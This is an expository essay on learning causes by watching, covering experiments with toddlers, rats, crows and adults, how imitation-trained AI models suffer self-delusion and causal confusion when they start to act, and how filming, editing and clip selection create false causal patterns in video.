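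Real door handles and remote controls do not work every time, so the same researchers then tested an unreliable machine. In *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2015), 32 children watched an adult place a red cylinder and a blue half-sphere on a box, six times each. The box lit up and made a sound every time, but a dispenser 30 cm away then released a marble on four of the six tries with one object and two of the six with the other. The children had never touched either object, and the adult never said that one of them made the machine work. When the children could choose between the objects, 23 of the 32 put the more reliable one on the box.

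These children may have favoured the object that had produced more marbles. In a second experiment, with 32 other toddlers, both objects produced four marbles, but one took six tries and the other took twelve. Twenty-two toddlers chose the object with the better rate. If they had copied what the adult did most often, they would have chosen the other object. They could, however, have been avoiding the object that failed more often, a possibility that Waismeyer and colleagues leave open.

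The children had also used the box themselves in a practice round with different objects. So they already knew that putting something on the box could release a marble, and watching taught them only which of the new objects to use.

The demonstration made this easier because the adult followed a fixed schedule. If someone at home used the cylinder only when she knew the dispenser was full, the cylinder would look more effective than it was. The experiment did not test whether toddlers would account for this.

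Toddlers also use the order of events. In *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023), an adult performed one action on a puzzle box, such as spinning a dial, and a sticker came out. She then performed a second action, such as pushing a button. The 41 children in the first experiment were significantly more likely to try the first action than the second. Another 42 children also favored the first action, even though it was further from the sticker dispenser and on a part that did not touch it.

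### When nobody moves the block

In all these experiments a person made the effect happen. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call thought most experts would be astonished if an ape saw the wind shake fruit out of a tree and then shook the branch itself. Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, tested whether toddlers also have difficulty reproducing an effect that they haven't seen a person cause.

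Toddlers (average age 24 months) and preschoolers (average age 47 months) watched a purple block slide along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a second block. A wire ran from the second block to a toy aeroplane, which lit up and spun as soon as the blocks touched. After four repetitions, the blocks touched but the aeroplane stayed off, and the researchers recorded whether each child looked at it in anticipation. Sixteen of the 18 children in each group did, so both groups had learned to predict when the aeroplane would turn on.

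The experimenter then gave the child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Ten of the 16 preschoolers who had passed the first test pushed it against the second block within a minute, but none of the 16 toddlers did. After the experimenter had shown them most of the movement, 14 toddlers completed it, but none of them looked up to see whether the aeroplane would start.

The researchers then changed what toddlers saw or heard. The table shows how many children looked at the aeroplane after pushing the block themselves. Looking at the aeroplane suggests that they thought the push might work.

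| What the children saw or heard | Looked at the aeroplane after their own push |
|---|---|
| Preschoolers: the block moved by itself | 14 of 16 |
| Toddlers: the block moved by itself | 0 of 14 |
| Toddlers: the same, but the aeroplane never failed to start | 1 of 14 |
| Toddlers: the experimenter's hand moved the block | 13 of 16 |
| Toddlers: the block moved by itself, then once with her hand | 9 of 16 |
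| Toddlers: the aeroplane sat directly on the second block, with no wire | 11 of 16 |
| Toddlers: she said "the block can make it go" and asked them to "make it go" | 8 of 16 |
| Toddlers: she said the same but asked them to "turn on the toy" | 10 of 16 |
| Toddlers: she only drew attention to the block | 1 of 16 |

In the fifth row, the experimenter's hand moved the block only once, at the end, and the aeroplane did not start. More than half of the toddlers still expected their own push to work, so they seem to have inferred what she was trying to do. However, the groups were small, and the researchers ran the experiments separately and did not randomly assign children to them.

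An assistant behind the stage moved the block with a lever and switched on the aeroplane with a button, so the block had no effect on the aeroplane. The assistant was a hidden common cause, as in the hidden-coin machine, although adults who saw the display believed that contact between the blocks started the toy. The toddlers who expected nothing from their own push were therefore right. They probably weren't allowing for hidden causes, though, because most of them did expect a result when the experimenter's hand appeared to move the block, and the assistant was operating the display then too.

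The preschoolers were wrong about the machine, but their guess led them to try the block, which could have shown them their mistake. Bonawitz and colleagues make the same point about adults, who can test whether a prediction reflects a cause without already believing that it does. The researchers suggest that very young children can predict events and plan actions, but only gradually learn that the same knowledge often supports both. Hearing the same words for both, as in "the block makes it go" and "can you make it go?", may help them connect the two.

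Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012), in *Giving the Giggles*, found the same failure in a new group of toddlers when the outcome was physical, but toddlers of the same age who predicted a psychological outcome also tried to produce it. So toddlers do not have this difficulty with every event that starts without a person.

Toddlers assume that unexplained events have causes. In an experiment in *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, some two-year-olds saw a box light up for no visible reason. When an adult later pressed a button that the children had never seen used with the light, 11 of 16 looked at the box. Among children who had instead seen a person's action account for the light, only 4 of 16 looked.

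Children can reasonably treat a person's actions as likely causes. When an event regularly happens just after a deliberate action, the action is more likely to have caused it than an unseen event that happened to coincide. This inference is sometimes wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a researcher who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a citywide power cut and worried that she had caused it.

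### Trusting the demonstrator, and copying steps that do nothing

Children also have to judge whether the person they are watching knows what she is doing. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues, 2012) describes how children infer what a person knows from the results of her actions, and also infer causes from what she knows. If a block fails to start a machine, a child may conclude that the adult who chose it doesn't understand the machine. If the adult says she understands it, the child may conclude that she is teaching and pick the same block. The second inference resembles the one in "Cause and Intent", where a knowledgeable co-worker's decision to pour two liquids was evidence that the flowers needed both.

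Someone who knows a machine well seldom takes unnecessary steps when using it, so a child who copies every step will usually get the same result. But children also copy steps that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call *overimitation*. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that overimitation begins between 18 months and three years of age and increases through childhood and into adulthood. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that chimpanzees do not overimitate.

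One explanation is causal confusion. Lyons, Young and Keil reported in 2007 that children treat an adult's arbitrary but deliberate steps as part of what produces the result. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes a finding by Frick and colleagues that fits this account. Children were less likely to copy a useless step, circling a bottle with a piece of string, when the demonstrator used a different tool to get the reward out. If she uses the same tool for both steps, its success in the second may make the first look useful.

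Another explanation is that children copy for social reasons, for example to please the adult or to follow what they take to be a convention. A study at a zoo, *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed much of the pressure to please. Visitors who did not know they were in an experiment saw a stranger open a transparent puzzle box once, using some clearly irrelevant steps, and then walk away. Most of the visitors who tried the box afterwards, adults as well as children, repeated the irrelevant steps.

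Young children also tend to learn less from a screen than from a live demonstration, which psychologists call the *video deficit*. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, showed 94 children aged five to eight useless steps with familiar objects, either live or on video. The older children copied more of these steps from a live demonstrator than from a video. The steps were equally useless in both cases, so confusion about causes does not easily explain the difference. A child who copies less from a video has therefore not necessarily understood less.

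Copying everything is useful for learning customs and rituals, since practicing alone would never reveal the right procedure, but it is less useful for finding causes. A child who copies all five steps of a demonstration and gets a sticker still doesn't know which steps were necessary. She would have to leave some out to learn that.

### Does practice teach more than watching?

For some skills, infants benefit from practice but not measurably from watching. *Shifting goals* compared infants who practised a two-step action, in which the first step was a means to the second, with infants who only watched such actions. The researchers matched each watcher with an infant who practised, and made sure the watcher saw more well-planned actions than the other infant had produced. Practice was still related to how well infants understood another person's goal, while watching brought no benefit to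 the watchers as a group.

*What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* reviews a series of studies on why infants younger than 18 months do not learn to use a tool, such as a rake for pulling in a toy, from an ordinary demonstration. Some may not understand what the adult wants, and others may need to see the action repeatedly over several weeks rather than twice in one session. Infants learned much better when the demonstration had a surprising result that they and the adult enjoyed together. The review also concludes that watching may teach infants more about a rake than handling one does, because an infant who waves a rake around may never find out that it can bring distant things closer.

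Adults generally learn causal structures better when they can intervene. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, summarise work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people tried to infer these structures from how events varied together, with no clues from timing. People who only watched learned something, and those who could intervene did somewhat better, though still far from perfectly. Lagnado and Sloman found similar results in 2004.

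The comparison does not isolate the value of choosing one's own actions, because the two groups also had different kinds of data. The watchers had observational data from a system running by itself, while the others had interventional data. A fairer test of passive learning would let the watchers see somebody else's interventions, as the toddlers at the marble machine did.

### Rats that made the tone themselves

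Rats provide the best-known evidence that an animal can distinguish observing an event from causing it after passive learning. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues trained rats over six days with lights, sounds and sugar water. A light came on before a tone on some trials and before sugar water on others. If the rats believed the light caused both, hearing the tone should make them expect sugar water, because the tone was a sign that the light had been on.

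In the test, the rats found a lever in the cage. For one group, pressing it sounded the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in a neighbouring cage that heard the tone at the same times but couldn't control it. A rat that causes the tone itself has no reason to think the light has been on, so it has no reason to expect food. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this with ringing your own doorbell, which doesn't tell you that you have a visitor.

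The results matched this reasoning. Rats that had produced the tone put their noses into the feeder less often than their partners did. With a control noise that had always come together with the sugar water in training, rats searched about equally often whether or not they had produced it. The analysis covered 23 of the original 32 rats, because five had not learned well enough in training and the equipment lost data from four.

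A second experiment, with 40 rats, changed the order of events. Some rats learned that the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar water. If the tone causes the light, producing the tone should still bring food, and these rats searched about as often whether they had produced the tone by pressing the lever or only heard it. Rats that had learned that the light came first searched less after producing the tone than after only hearing it. *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, a follow-up, points out that theories based purely on association predict no such difference.

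Timing makes the second experiment less clear-cut. While the tone was sounding, the rats that had pressed the lever searched less overall, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of training. The difference appeared 10 to 20 seconds after the tone stopped, when rats trained on the sequence of tone, light and food would have expected the food. That is late for the other rats to be expecting it.

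In 2009, Dwyer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They replicated the main result but also recorded what the rats did with the lever. Rats that had caused the tone spent much more time pressing while it sounded, so they may have searched the feeder less simply from being busy with the lever. Blaisdell and colleagues had already considered this objection and replied that rats whose presses produced the noise searched the feeder as often as their partners, and that the overall rate of pressing did not differ between the rats that caused the tone and those that only heard it.

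Bowers and Timberlake used 20 rats and finer measurements to try to determine whether causal reasoning or competition between two movements explained the earlier result. Ten times a second, equipment recorded whether each rat was touching the lever, had its head in the feeder or was standing on either of two platforms by the back wall. They replicated the main result, but the details fitted neither explanation. They propose that a hungry rat grabs or bites a lever much as it would seize a cricket. In their account, a press therefore tends to come at a peak of food-seeking, when the rat would respond differently to any sound.

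Rats reliably search less after a tone they have caused, as the causal diagram predicts, but it is unclear whether they do so because they have worked out where the tone came from. Searching less is also an easier test than devising a new action. Bonawitz and colleagues knew of no study in which an animal had seen that one event predicted another and then spontaneously found a new way to bring it about.

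### Five crows and a falling block

Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, looked for this ability in New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. They used a transparent box with a small platform inside that turned and released a piece of meat when a block fell on it. At first the block sat on a ledge inside the box, and a second piece of meat was tied to the block. When the crows pulled at this second piece, they accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and got both pieces.

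On other trials, the researchers put the block on the ground outside. To get the meat, a crow had to pick up the block and drop it through the correct one of six holes. A crow that had understood what the falling block did might do this, but one that had only learned to repeat rewarded movements would not, because it had never received a reward for lifting the block.

None of the five crows succeeded in 100 attempts each. By the last attempts, they no longer touched the block, although they still collected the meat eagerly when the block was on the ledge. When the researchers rewarded each stage of the movement, three other crows learned to put the block in the hole after an average of 112 trials, so crows are physically capable of the task.

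The researchers gave 22 two-year-olds the same box with marbles instead of meat. They excluded one child who solved it before seeing the block fall. Fifteen of the other 21 solved it, after about six trials on average. Of the 14 successful children with usable video, nine put the block straight into the correct hole. The other five tried a wrong hole first and may have succeeded by trial and error.

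Five crows are too few to show that the species lacks the ability. If 30% of crows could solve the problem, all five would fail about 17% of the time. If crows succeeded as often as the children did, all five would fail only about 0.2% of the time, so a success rate that high is much less plausible. The conditions also differed. An adult told the children they were playing a ball game and kept encouraging them to get the ball, though she did not tell them how.

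In *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015) called the conclusion premature, citing problems with both the method and the theory behind it. Von Bayern had earlier found that after crows had pushed a platform down with their beaks, they would drop stones on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues had already addressed this finding, arguing that those crows had felt the platform move, whereas their own crows had only seen one object move another. In both experiments, the crows set events in motion themselves rather than watching a demonstrator do so.

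Taylor (2020) reviews further evidence that New Caledonian crows do not understand causal mechanisms they cannot observe. Chimpanzees may do better with visible sequences of events. *Chimpanzees use observed temporal directionality to learn novel causal relations* reports that they can learn new causal relations from the order of events they watch.

### The same records with two different diagrams

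The clearest evidence of how observers can use causal assumptions comes from adults, because researchers can tell them what to assume. Waldmann and Hagmayer gave 48 students the same records of 20 chimpanzees, showing whether each animal had raised or normal levels of three invented substances. Eight animals had raised levels of all three, eight had normal levels of all three, and four had mixed results.

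Each student read one of two versions of the instructions. One described a common cause, in which pixin raises both sonin and xanthan. The other described a chain, in which sonin raises pixin and pixin raises xanthan. The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have raised levels of xanthan. The table gives their average answers, with the correct ones in brackets.

| What the students knew about sonin | Common cause | Chain |
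|---|---|---|
| A doctor found that it was raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| A doctor raised it | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| A doctor found that it was normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| A doctor lowered it | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

If pixin is the common cause, raising sonin artificially has no effect on xanthan, so xanthan should be raised in half of the animals, as in the records. If sonin starts the chain, raising it should raise xanthan in most of them. The students' answers reflected this difference, even though the records included no interventions.

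They did worst when the doctor lowered sonin. In an earlier version with 50 students and five substances, some students explained that lowering a normal level might push other substances below normal too, and the records could not rule this out. Individual answers also varied widely, so the averages do not show that every student reasoned correctly. Two more experiments varied how common the first cause was and how strong its effects were, and the students' predictions depended on these figures as well as on the diagram.

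Sloman and Lagnado found a similar distinction using only verbal descriptions. They told people that A usually causes B and that B usually causes C. People were more willing to believe that A had happened if someone had prevented B than if B had simply not occurred. The same reasoning applies to the gas grill, where lowering the flame by other means doesn't turn the knob.

The two groups of students made different predictions from identical records because they had different diagrams. In *Beyond the Information Given*, Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006) argue that people who knew only how events vary together could not distinguish the implications of observing an event from those of causing it. A learner with good causal assumptions can therefore predict the effects of actions it has only watched or never seen.

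When toddlers watch a person act, they can treat the action as a likely cause, even though no one has given them a causal diagram. They can then use the results to decide which action or object works, as they did with the marble machine. Watching people is therefore more useful to them than watching objects move by themselves, provided that the people are not responding to something the child cannot see.

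## What goes wrong when a model trained by watching starts to act?

A model trained by watching learns from recordings in which a demonstrator chose every action. When the model starts choosing actions itself, patterns that held in the recordings can break. This causes two kinds of failure, neither of which appears while the model is only predicting recordings.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

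The model predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model instead plays the game itself by sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do, it picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records, box 1 held the prize every time the expert opened it, so the model is certain it will find a prize, when the true chance is 50%.

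Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what is inside. When the expert chooses, the correct inference is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

When the model chooses, it should be

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first formula has an extra term, P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would open that box given where the prize is. This is 1 if the box holds the prize and 0 if it doesn't, so the expert's choice alone reveals the location. The model chose without knowing the location, so its choice reveals nothing about it, and the second formula omits the term. Before the box is open, the first formula gives a probability of 1 that it holds the prize, and the second gives 1/2. In the same way, the visitor who pushed the barometer's needle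 down should ignore the reading.

The repair needs a causal assumption, because the records would look the same if a host waited for someone to choose a box and then put the prize in it. In that case, the model would be correct to predict a prize every time.

### Why failure may not correct the mistake

Ortega and colleagues tested whether a model switches buttons after repeated losses. One of five buttons pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which button is best and presses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

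Suppose the model presses button 3 and wins nothing. The best button fails a third as often as the others, so this failure should cut the odds that button 3 is best to a third of what they were. But the expert presses the best button six times as often as any particular other one, so a model that treats its own press as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the probability that button 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should have fallen to about 8%.

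The paper shows three runs of 20 presses for each way of treating the model's actions. When the model treated them as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong button in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pressed button 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more buttons early on, and 14 of the last 15 presses across the three runs were on the best button.

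Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 steps. In one setting, a model that had learned only from recordings picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it was right a fifth of the time. In slightly different settings, such a model matched the expert. The result depends on whether the feedback is reliable enough to outweigh the false evidence from the model's own choices. Feedback can outweigh that evidence more easily when the expert is careless, because each of the expert's choices is then weaker evidence.

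Text can produce the same error. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, although the customer has said that the menu has tacos instead. People who write such a sentence have usually seen the menu, so the sentence is normally evidence of what is on it. If a language model generates the sentence by chance and then processes it like any other text, it wrongly treats its own output as evidence that there are cheeseburgers.

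### When self-delusion disappears

If the model can see where the prize is, the two formulas give the same answer, since its choice adds nothing to what it already knows. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion also disappears if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and their results. It becomes negligible if the model observes enough to identify any such factor, which they expect in many practical settings.

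A model can also safely copy an expert who knows no more than it does. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 32,000 games in which a standard algorithm tried to find the best button by pressing buttons and observing the results. The model did about as well as the algorithm, whose choices depended only on results that the model could also see.

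This also helps explain why the agents trained by Lampinen and colleagues could learn to experiment from records. Their demonstrator chose its experiments at random, so copying it gave the agents no reason to treat their own choices of experiment as evidence about the causal graph.

### The brake light

The other failure can happen even when the model sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking in the recordings very well, so the model may learn to brake only when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same model learns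 to drive well.

In *causal confusion*, a model imitating an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. Researchers produced it in five simulated tasks, including a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and the video game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to what the model could see. In the video games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Models that saw it needed many more demonstrations to match models that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, seeing the previous action made the model better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

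De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment, in which models learned to drive in a realistic video game with or without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A car's recent path helps a model judge its speed, but it also reveals what the driver has just been doing. Drivers mostly keep doing the same thing, so a model can predict their actions well by repeating the last one. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). If a driver waits at a red light for 100 frames and then drives for 100, a model that always repeats the previous action will get 198 of 199 predictions right.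 But if that model controls the car, the car will never move when the light turns green.

Wen and colleagues trained models to imitate an expert in six simulated movement tasks, using pairs of successive frames. In all six, the model's actions were easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's were from the expert's own. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller for the model than for the expert. The models that repeated themselves most tended to perform worst. One walking robot fell because its knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

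Analysing the recordings more cleverly may not reveal the real causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues applied a standard test to the hill-climbing car, checking whether each variable still helped to predict the expert's action once the previous moment was known. The car's position and speed did cause the expert's actions, but they added almost nothing to the prediction because the previous moment already determined both. The irrelevant variable scored slightly higher than either real cause.

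### What the remedies need

One remedy is to let the model try things out. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden, then ran different combinations and favoured those that earned more reward. On the hopping robot, this took tens of attempts, while an established method that also learns by acting took about 1,500. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles as inputs and discarded the number in the corner. It needs a score for each attempt, a setting where failures are tolerable, and a way to divide the scene into separate features.

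If no score is available, an expert can correct the model. In a widely used method called DAgger, the model acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action. A model that relies on the brake light will have the light off as it approaches a pedestrian, and the expert will label this situation "brake", which breaks the false pattern. DAgger needed hundreds of labels for the hill-climbing car and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. De Haan and colleagues needed far fewer by asking the expert only about situations in which different versions of their model disagreed, but that approach did not work on the video games.

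Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* for cases where the expert knows something hidden from the model. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. The game then continues from the model's action, not the expert's. When the model opens box 1, the expert names box 2 half the time, so the model learns that its own choice gives no information about where the prize is.

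This resembles DAgger but corrects the bias from a hidden factor, which remains however powerful the model is and however many recordings it has. DAgger prepares a model for situations that the expert's recordings don't cover, and becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert.

Stored recordings can't replace the expert here. If the model opens box 1 but the recording shows the expert opening box 2, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. A different recording that starts with box 1 won't help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone in such cases as an open problem that would require assumptions about the hidden factor.

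Swamy and colleagues later proved that models that practise during training can match the expert's average performance in the long run, with or without an expert to question. Their proof assumes that what happens eventually reveals the hidden factor, and that the model can recover from early mistakes, which a robot can't do if it breaks the only glass in the kitchen.

Some remedies need less intervention, or none. Wen and colleagues used only recordings, and trained their model to discard information about the previous action unless it was also relevant to the next one. This improved performance significantly, though Swamy and colleagues argue that such methods can't offer strong guarantees. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires control over only the starting situation of each demonstration, which helps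 identify signals that the model should ignore.

Better sensors can prevent self-delusion by revealing a hidden factor, but they may also give the model another misleading signal like the brake light. A designer therefore can't fix both failures simply by giving the model more information.

### Do newer models still fail in these ways?

Small language models still tend to copy their past actions. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models a choice of ten buttons and a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, but it settled too early on the best button it had tried. Reinforcement learning cut the small model's copying from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repetitions, but the model still copied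 often when there were many.

In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models also earned more after training on this kind of game, but they became more likely to abandon the best option permanently.

A related problem appears in long calculations. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes there were, the more new ones the models made, and this happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Again the model treats its own output as a guide to what should come next, although here there is no expert with hidden knowledge.

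Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have ignored their earlier answers, which could help for the same reason that removing the history helped the other models.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, show what happens when a language model copies a demonstrator with hidden knowledge. The demonstrator was the same model with the solution to each maths problem in its prompt. Its answers contained about 9 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with 183 when it had no solution to consult. The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other and tested it on problems from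 a maths competition:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.0% |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.2% |

The model had learned to write as though it knew the answer, which left it less able to notice its mistakes. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts avoided this and raised the score slightly, to 56.0%. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student generally can't match a teacher that has information the student lacks. Under a common training method, the student learns the average of what the teacher might do, which in the two-box example means picking each box half the time.

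Robots trained by imitation still show causal confusion. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book was on top, vertically. A white background was correlated with horizontal pulls in the demonstrations, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw one, and the book on top fell. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations. *BPP* (2026) reports that giving robots a history of what they have seen often makes them perform worse, partly because of copying and partly because they learn other irrelevant patterns in that history.

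Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call such errors "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They added a small network that adjusts the movements of a pretrained robot model, and trained it on moments when a person took over. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 95%. When the network also received the robot model's planned movement, the success rate fell to 40%. The network could then cancel the planned movement, which left it to learn the whole task from a few corrections. The brake light example is different because more data would not remove that shortcut, but in both cases extra information made performance worse.

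The researchers also compared remedies on a real robot that had to plug connectors into sockets. Two hours of human corrections raised success from 10% to 53% when used to train the small network, and to 20% when used to retrain the whole model. A reinforcement learning method that started from two hours of demonstrations and then practised on the robot reached 3%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts.

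The researchers could not retrain GPT-6 Astra, so in its prompt they described each time a person had taken over the robot, including what the model had tried to do and where the person had moved the robot. After two or three takeovers at the same point, that type of failure often largely stopped. The prompts also identified which actions were the model's own, information that a model trained on the two boxes fails to use.

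## How do filming, framing and editing create false causal patterns?

Video can omit things that the demonstrator knows, and it also reflects the choices of the people who film and edit it. They decide where to point the camera, when to record and which clips to keep, often because of what is about to happen or has just happened. A causal graph of a video should include these choices because they help produce the data.

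### The zoom before the shot

Suppose a camera operator filming football zooms in whenever a player looks ready to shoot, which happens in 20% of attacks. In the footage, a shot follows 50% of zooms but only 5% of attacks without a zoom, so 14% of all attacks end in a shot (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14). If the operator zoomed in on attacks picked at random, a shot would follow 14% of the time, because zooming doesn't affect what the players do.

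In the causal graph, arrows run from the signs to both the zoom and the shot, but none runs from the zoom to the shot, so the zoom is like the barometer's needle. If the picture shows the signs, a model could in principle adjust for them, but positivity fails, as it did with the driver who braked only for hazards, because the operator always zooms when the signs appear. If she missed half of the signs at random, a shot would follow 50% of the signs whether or not she zoomed, which would show that zooming has no effect on the shot.

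These figures are invented, but *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (Wei, Lim and colleagues, 2018) found that real camera movements contain patterns a model can exploit. The researchers trained a neural network to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The network saw only how each part of the picture moved from frame to frame. The clips came from UCF101, a popular collection of videos of human actions, where about 46% of the videos have black borders and 73% have significant camera movement.

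| Clips used for training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original clips | 98% |
| After blanking out the black borders | 90% |
| Clips that software can steady, before steadying | 88% |
| The same clips after steadying | 75% |

Video compression leaves black borders slightly brighter than black, and this faint brightness changes differently over time in forward and backward playback, so a network can use the borders to tell which way a clip is playing. After removing the borders, the researchers grouped the clips whose direction the network was most confident about. In some groups the camera consistently zoomed in, and in others it tilted down. If people zoom in more often than they zoom out, a clip that zooms out is probably running backwards.

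Steadying the footage may have lowered accuracy partly by removing camera movements that followed real events. For example, a camera that tilts down to follow a falling ball shows which way the ball fell. The experiment shows only that operators' movements have a typical direction in time, not that operators were anticipating anything.

Another suspected clue, video compression, turned out to be harmless. Most online video is compressed by storing many frames as changes from earlier ones, which might reveal the direction of time. Wei and colleagues took videos without such compression, compressed copies of them forwards and backwards, and trained and tested on every combination. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 59%.

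Networks trained on steadied clips without borders still learned a good deal about real motion. On clips from Flickr, the network was right 81% of the time, the same as people who saw equally short extracts. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and colleagues also trained a network on 15,000 simulated billiards clips, which had no camera operator. It scored 97% when the balls slowed through friction and 95% when they lost energy in collisions. With neither, the motion looks the same forwards and backwards, and the network scored 50%. It was also right on 85% of 167 shots from real tournaments, which the researchers had first converted to an overhead view so that balls rolling towards the camera would not seem to speed up.

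### Playing time backwards, or too slowly

The order of events in a video is useful evidence about causes only if the editor hasn't changed it. Film-makers sometimes reverse a shot as a special effect or to film a dangerous scene more safely, and Wei and colleagues used their network to detect such shots. In a reversed clip, effects appear before their causes, so a broken cup might reassemble and rise onto a table.

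People notice some reversals much more easily than others. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) reports that viewers of three-second clips correctly identified the direction of time in 81–85% of cases for motions such as falling, walking forwards and dividing material by hand. For back-and-forth motion such as sawing, the figure was only 61%. Reversing these clips also does less harm, since the motion looks much the same in either direction.

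Changing a clip's playback speed distorts how strong an effect appears. If an editor slows a clip to half speed, a dropped ball takes twice as long to land and seems to accelerate at a quarter of the real rate. *The Pulse of Motion* (2026) presents a model that estimates a clip's true frame rate from the motion in it, because the frame rate listed in the file may be wrong.

Slow motion can create the same kind of false pattern as the zoom. Sports broadcasters slow down replays of important moments, so a model might learn that slow movement makes a goal more likely. If the broadcast shows the goal live and then in a replay, the model also sees the same ball enter the net twice.

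### The clips that nobody keeps

Selecting which footage to keep creates a different false pattern. Suppose a doorbell camera films a garden, and a fox appears in 10% of minutes. On stormy nights, lightning strikes in 10% of minutes, whether or not the fox is there. The owner keeps only the one-minute clips that show the fox, the lightning or both.

| | Out of 1,000 stormy minutes filmed | Out of the 190 minutes kept |
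|---|---|---|
| Lightning when the fox appears | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Lightning when there is no fox | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |

In the kept clips, the fox seems to prevent lightning. The graph has arrows from both the fox and the lightning to the owner's decision to keep a clip. Neither event affects the other and they have no common cause, but a viewer who sees only the kept clips knows that the owner must have kept any clip without the fox because it showed lightning. Keeping some uneventful footage weakens this pattern without removing it. If the owner also kept a tenth of the uneventful minutes, lightning would strike in 53% of the clips without a fox.

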